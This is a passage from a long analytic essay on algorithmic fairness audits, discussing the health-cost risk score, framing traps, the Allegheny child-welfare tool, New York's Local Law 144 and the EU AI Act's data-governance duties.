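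Benjamin objects to the study's wording where it cites Black patients' lower trust in medicine. She says the problem is the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. She also asks readers to imagine a tool that predicts costs being used on Henrietta Lacks, a Black cancer patient whom Johns Hopkins Hospital admitted to a segregated ward in 1951. The tool would have sent her home because hospitals spent little on patients like her, even if nobody on duty intended it.

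The best reply is that the researchers and the developer removed 84 per cent of the measured surplus illness by changing the label, without first establishing why spending differed. The $1,801 gap still has no full explanation, so waiting for one would have delayed the correction for patients.

I think the reply refutes a stronger claim than the one Benjamin makes. It doesn't refute her third premise, because a patient who gets a care manager may still live two bus rides from a specialist. The general reason, which Fazelpour and Lipton give in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, is that the same disparity can have different causes that need different remedies. If distance keeps Black patients' spending down, a clinic could pay for transport, but that won't help if the cause is that doctors refer them to specialists less often. A hospital can choose patients for a programme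 without knowing the cause, but it can't close the spending gap without knowing it.

Benjamin's first premise is harder to assess because it makes a causal claim about a gap that researchers haven't fully explained. Poverty and distance may account for part of the gap. She would probably answer that poverty and distance have a racial history too. That seems right, but then "valued less" summarizes many causes rather than identifying one.

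### The framing trap and four related errors

Selbst and colleagues name five traps for researchers who try to make algorithms fair. The most important is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a court:

1. Fairness in pretrial detention is about who stays in jail.
2. A risk tool's fairness guarantee covers only its scores.
3. Judges decide who stays in jail, and they don't follow the scores consistently.
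4. So the guarantee doesn't show that detention is fair.

Suppose a tool flags 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants. If judges detain 90% of the flagged Black defendants, 60% of the flagged white defendants and nobody else, 270 Black and 180 white defendants stay in jail, a disparity that comparing the tool's flag rates would not reveal.

Judges can produce a gap without treating anyone differently by race. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites Megan Stevenson's finding that risk assessment in Kentucky helped white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within a county, release rates rose about equally for both groups. Invented figures show how this can happen:

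| | Rural county | Urban county |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 300 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 700 |
| Released before the tool | 50% | 50% |
| Released after the tool | 70% | 55% |

Across both counties, the release rate rises from 50 to 66 per cent for white defendants and from 50 to 57 per cent for Black defendants. An auditor who studied only the score would find nothing that explains the difference.

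But in the same example, an auditor who has the judges' decisions can examine those as the output. This is still a statistical audit, because it uses only a table of groups, places and decisions. The framing trap is therefore a strong objection to auditing a score on its own, but a weak objection to statistical auditing in general. The table can't show why rural judges responded more.

The other four traps are easier to state:

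- The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting for which it was not designed. Even two courts may differ enough to make this a mistake.
- The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical.
- The *ripple effect trap* is ignoring how a tool changes the people who use it. A judge who sees a risk score at every sentencing may come to care more about preventing crime and less about rehabilitation.
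- The *solutionism trap* is assuming that the best answer must involve technology.

Better data can help with the portability and ripple effect traps, since a researcher can test a tool in a new court or compare sentences before and after a court starts using it. The formalism and solutionism traps are different because they concern what the court ought to do.

### Is fairness a property of algorithms at all?

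Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, takes the framing trap further. He writes as a former member of the research community he criticises. The core of the argument is short:

1. What helps or harms people is the decision that an institution makes and carries out.
2. An algorithm's statistical properties have only a loose connection with those results.
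3. So fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, and looking for it in the algorithm is a category error.

Narayanan adds that comparing groups can miss a harm that everyone suffers. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. Journalists in Germany found that one video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool like that could treat every racial group alike and still be useless. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who refuses parole to everyone regardless of the facts. Comparing groups would reveal no problem, even though every prisoner would have grounds for complaint.

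Even if Narayanan's conclusion is right, an algorithm can still be tested on its own. Road safety depends on drivers, vehicles and roads together, but a mechanic can find a faulty brake without studying the traffic. How much an algorithm's fault matters depends on how closely people follow its output. At the hospital in the health-risk study, doctors' judgement barely changed the racial make-up of the programme, so the fault in the score still affected which patients were enrolled. In Kentucky, the judges' own decisions had more effect on the outcome.

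Narayanan allows for this, calling fairness measures "at best diagnostics" that may alert us to discrimination in the larger system. He also lists a few cases in which exposing a disparity led to a change. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening résumés, Facebook altered how it delivers advertisements, and British police revised a tool that had flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods too often. The remaining disagreement is about how typical these cases are, and he thinks they are rare.

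### Why algorithms may be easier to correct than people

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and co-author of the health-risk study, drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares it with an experiment on hiring that he and Marianne Bertrand published in 2004. They invented résumés, gave half of them distinctively Black names at random, and faxed them to employers for months. White names brought 50 per cent more calls for interviews. The experiment established discrimination on average but couldn't show that any particular firm was guilty. His argument can be put like this:

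1. Finding discrimination by people takes elaborate experiments, because people's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.
2. With an algorithm, a researcher can ask what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the answers.
3. An organisation can update software, while training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best.
4. So discrimination by algorithms is easier both to find and to fix.

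Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein added in 2018 that building an algorithm forces an organisation to spell out its aims, which exposes trade-offs that people can otherwise leave vague. Mullainathan also says in *Keeping Algorithms Fair* (Communications of the ACM) that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about the human decisions we rely on now.

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported that the article met plenty of resistance, and described a field divided between people who want to fix biased systems and people who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions.

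Running an algorithm many times on the same question shows what it does, but recognising a mistake requires knowing the right answer, and nobody in the COMPAS dispute knew it. An algorithm that is easy to update may also be hard to repair for good. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare algorithm, but in the live pilot it wrongly flagged a different set of people.

People who quote the headline tend to leave out Mullainathan's conditions. His argument requires "proper regulation", which he says the United States lacks. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors would have to examine that data. He also concedes that better algorithms won't resolve structural bias, which is roughly Benjamin's third premise.

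### Where the policy-minded statisticians agree with the critics

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend statistical methods, but they call the popular fairness measures poor tools for detecting discriminatory algorithms. They also think that designing an algorithm to satisfy these measures can hurt the groups the measures are meant to protect.

Even calibration, which they regard as generally desirable, is a weak guarantee. Suppose a bank gives every applicant in a district the district's average risk of default, 20 per cent. Half the applicants have a true risk of 5 per cent and the other half 35 per cent. The score is calibrated, since 20 per cent of the people who receive it default. If the bank lends only to people with a risk below 10 per cent, it rejects everyone in the district, including the half who would have qualified on their own records. A bank that wanted to avoid minority applicants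 could do this deliberately, by ignoring income and credit history. This closely resembles redlining, which American banks once practised.

They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike, whatever their group. This may mean using a protected trait such as sex. Women are less likely than men with similar records to commit another violent crime, so a score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk.

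In a 2023 version of the paper, written with three others, Corbett-Davies and Goel put more weight on policy. They argue that common fairness constraints typically lead to decisions that could be better for everyone involved. In their college admissions example, such a constraint produces a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted by pursuing those two goals directly. They conclude that designers have to think about the consequences of each decision in its setting, as they would for any other policy.

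Narayanan asks for something similar when he recommends more cost–benefit analysis. He cites a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even short jail stays so harmful that, according to Stevenson and Mayson, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. They reached this conclusion through quantitative analysis, but without auditing an algorithm. If they are right, the accuracy of COMPAS across races matters much less than whether courts should detain people on such predictions at all.

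### Does a belief's origin bear on its truth?

Philosophers have a general objection to judging conclusions by their history. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it passed later tests, and the daydream is neither here nor there. To reject a belief merely because of where it came from is known as the *genetic fallacy*. Applied to algorithms, the argument is:

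1. Whether a prediction is true depends on what happens, not on how anyone arrived at it.
2. A researcher can compare a score's predictions with what happens.
3. So a researcher can establish how accurate a score is without knowing the history of its training data.

This holds when the test data don't share the training data's bias. The health-cost score was trained on billing records, and blood tests revealed its faults. If the blood tests had shown that groups with equal scores were equally ill, the score would have been a sound guide to illness despite the unequal spending in its training data.

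A statistical audit fails when the test data come from the same source as the training data, as they usually do. A developer typically takes one file, trains on 80 per cent of the cases and tests on some of the rest. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes its test sets as "unbiased", but a footnote explains that they are only random samples of the original files. One of these is the COMPAS file, where the same police forces made the arrests in both the training and test data. Testing on such a sample is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, as a man does in Wittgenstein's example. As the two worlds with identical arrest records showed, this kind of test can't reveal a gap between label and target.

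The same paper proposes a way to detect label bias without outside information. The researchers check whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group than in the other, since wrong labels should make that group harder to predict. The measure responded as intended when they changed labels at random, and it may be useful as a warning. But a group can be harder to predict for many reasons, and a consistent distortion, such as police watching everyone with a prior record more closely, might make the labels easier to predict. The measure would also have to give the same result in the two worlds.

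The history of a score doesn't make its predictions false, and critics who talk as if it did are mistaken. But history is evidence about whether a test of the score is any good. Even to judge that blood tests are independent of billing, a researcher has to know how laboratories and insurers produce their records, so some history is needed to justify ignoring the rest.

Knowing the history behind the data also helps in judging how long an accurate score will stay accurate. *The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) points out that if a reform reduced reoffending in Black communities, a score trained on older records would continue to overestimate the risk there. At the clinic by the river, clean wells would gradually make northerners healthier, and a nurse who knew about the tannery would expect the change before it appeared in the error rates.

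Green and Hu also argue that accurate predictions can be unjust to use. They attribute Black Americans' higher measured reoffending to centuries of discrimination, so they argue that jailing people on that basis punishes them for what was done to them. The argument from truth does not answer this objection, because it concerns whether a prediction is correct, not what a court may do with it.

### Values in the inference itself

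Johnson attacks the idea of a purely mathematical conclusion from another side, with an argument that philosophers of science call the argument from *inductive risk*:

1. Evidence about past cases never guarantees a prediction about a new one, so anyone who accepts the prediction may be wrong.
2. How sure one should be before accepting it depends on how bad a mistake would be.
3. How bad a mistake would be is partly an ethical matter.
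4. So accepting a prediction involves ethical values.

A program that detects people correctly 75 per cent of the time can be acceptable for switching on office lights but would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

Johnson thinks it does little to defend the neutrality of algorithms to say that a program should only report probabilities and leave people to accept or reject them. COMPAS, for example, gives a score, and the judge decides what to do about it. But many programs in use do classify people, and judges tend to treat a score as authoritative. Values also enter earlier, when a developer chooses a *loss function*, the rule that sets how heavily each kind of error counts during training. For the clinic's two-feature rule, counting a missed patient as five times worse than a wasted visit would change the weights on medicines and emergency visits.

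Johnson's other argument concerns supposedly neutral virtues such as simplicity. The makers of the sleeping pill Ambien recommended the same dose for men and women because that was the simpler rule. Women clear the drug more slowly, and about twenty years passed before research on driving showed that many women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Whether a simple rule is harmless depends on the people it covers. Johnson thinks researchers found this rule natural because they treated men as the standard case.

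These arguments show that an audit needs more than mathematics, but they don't show that it needs the history of the data. An auditor could state openly that a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm and apply that weighting to the records without learning how they arose. The Ambien case comes closer to showing that the history is needed. A researcher who knew who had served as the standard case would have known what to check, although a measurement was still what revealed the error.

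Stinson asks whether an algorithm can be biased, or only its data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Stinson separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, and gives examples of biases located in the algorithm. One example is *k-means*, a standard method that sorts cases into k groups by placing k centres as close to the cases as possible.

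Suppose a county wants to place two clinics along a road. Fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 20. The county chooses the sites that minimise the total squared distance between people and their nearest clinic, which puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other at about kilometre 10.4. A hundred people then live within half a kilometre of a clinic, while the other two have to travel almost ten. Every address in the file is correct, and the outcome results from the rule, which gives little weight to small groups because it adds up squared distances over everyone.

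So LeCun's claim is false, at least as a general statement. But this kind of bias is the easiest for a mathematician to find, since it is visible in the formula, so its existence doesn't support the view that auditors must study where data come from.

Stinson's example of British school grades in 2020 is less clear-cut. After the pandemic cancelled final exams, officials used a model that tied students' grades closely to their school's past results. If a school had never produced a top grade, none of its students could get one. The historical results were complete and the average pattern was real. Students objected that a grade should reflect their own work, and analysing the data could not have settled whether they were right.

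### The Allegheny child-welfare score

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a computer score to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records, such as those from jails, welfare programmes and public mental-health services, to predict whether authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

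Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of screening decisions. If the county had acted on the score alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated would have been 20 per cent. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9 per cent. Anyone who audited only the score would therefore have overstated the gap in actual investigations. This is a clear example of what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap, although it took a statistical comparison to reveal it.

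The researchers interviewed the screeners to find out how they did this. The score ignores what the caller alleges. Screeners considered the allegation and also made allowances for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses, but an audit file contains no record of either.

In an earlier evaluation, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019), at Stanford, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They found that the racial gap in the rate at which the county opened cases had narrowed. This is consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues, who compared screeners who had the score with the score alone, whereas Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared them with screeners who had no score. Decisions based on the score alone can have a larger racial gap than the screeners' decisions, even if having the score helps screeners narrow their own gap.

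Neither study shows how large the gap ought to be. If Black children in the county were in greater danger, perhaps because more of their families were poor, some gap would be justified, and narrowing it might leave children unprotected. The label can't settle this, because it records removal from home, which caseworkers and courts decide. If they remove Black children more readily than other children in similar circumstances, an accurate prediction of removal overstates the danger those children face.

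Hospital records help somewhat as a second measurement. In a 2020 study, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the tool, found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. Caseworkers don't decide which children get injured, so the score seems to track some real danger. But this overall association doesn't show that a given score means the same danger for a Black child as for a white one.

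Virginia Eubanks observed in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the county records behind the score cover people who use public services. They include a parent who relies on a public clinic but not one who sees a therapist through private insurance. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined the tool's design documents and data. They objected to inputs that record whether a family member has *ever* been in jail or in the public mental-health system, because a family can never clear such a record. Researchers could measure the effect of removing these inputs, but they had to know how the county collects its records to see why private patients were missing.

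In Allegheny, statistical analysis was enough to detect the disparity and show that screeners reduced it. The explanation came from interviews and knowledge of the records. The evidence on what the gap should be is still incomplete.

### Two legal models of an audit

American employment law has long used a disparity as a starting point. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high school diploma requirement for promotion excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive, because it had little to do with job performance. Regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. As Selbst and colleagues stress, a lower rate only opens the inquiry. The employer can then show that the test is related to the job, and the employee can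 answer that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor examine them every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group in that category. The result is the *impact ratio*, for which the law sets no minimum. If a tool selects 60 of 200 white applicants and 42 of 200 Black applicants, the rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70.

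This measure uses no recorded outcomes, so label bias can't distort it, and it belongs to the type that Fawkes and colleagues found most robust. But it is robust because it leaves so much out, including whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Even choosing applicants by lottery would give an impact ratio of about 1. Whether a tool picks capable people was the deciding issue in *Griggs* and is the test that Narayanan says vendors avoid. The audit also covers only people who applied, so an employer whose advertisements discourage Black applicants could still report a good ratio.

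Compliance looks poor as well. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tool is covered, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

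The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the other camp's idea of an audit. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, to examine where their data came from, how they were collected and, for personal data, why they were first collected. Providers must also state what the data are meant to measure, and look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. The developer of a score like the health-cost one would have to write down that spending stands for illness, which would at least give somebody a reason to question it.

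The Act is much vaguer about method. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the law for not defining how providers should show that they have looked hard enough for bias. Its experiments also suggest that adding more people from a neglected group, an obvious response, can make bias worse. When the researchers mislabelled a fifth of a disadvantaged group's positive cases, in six of eight comparisons leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in missed cases than including it, though most of the differences were within the range of chance. Providers of most high-risk systems also carry out the assessment themselves, so a company could describe its data history in a few bland sentences without an outsider checking them first.

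These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the Act doesn't oblige providers to carry out the examination, and there is no evidence yet on whether it would catch a label like the one in the health-cost score.
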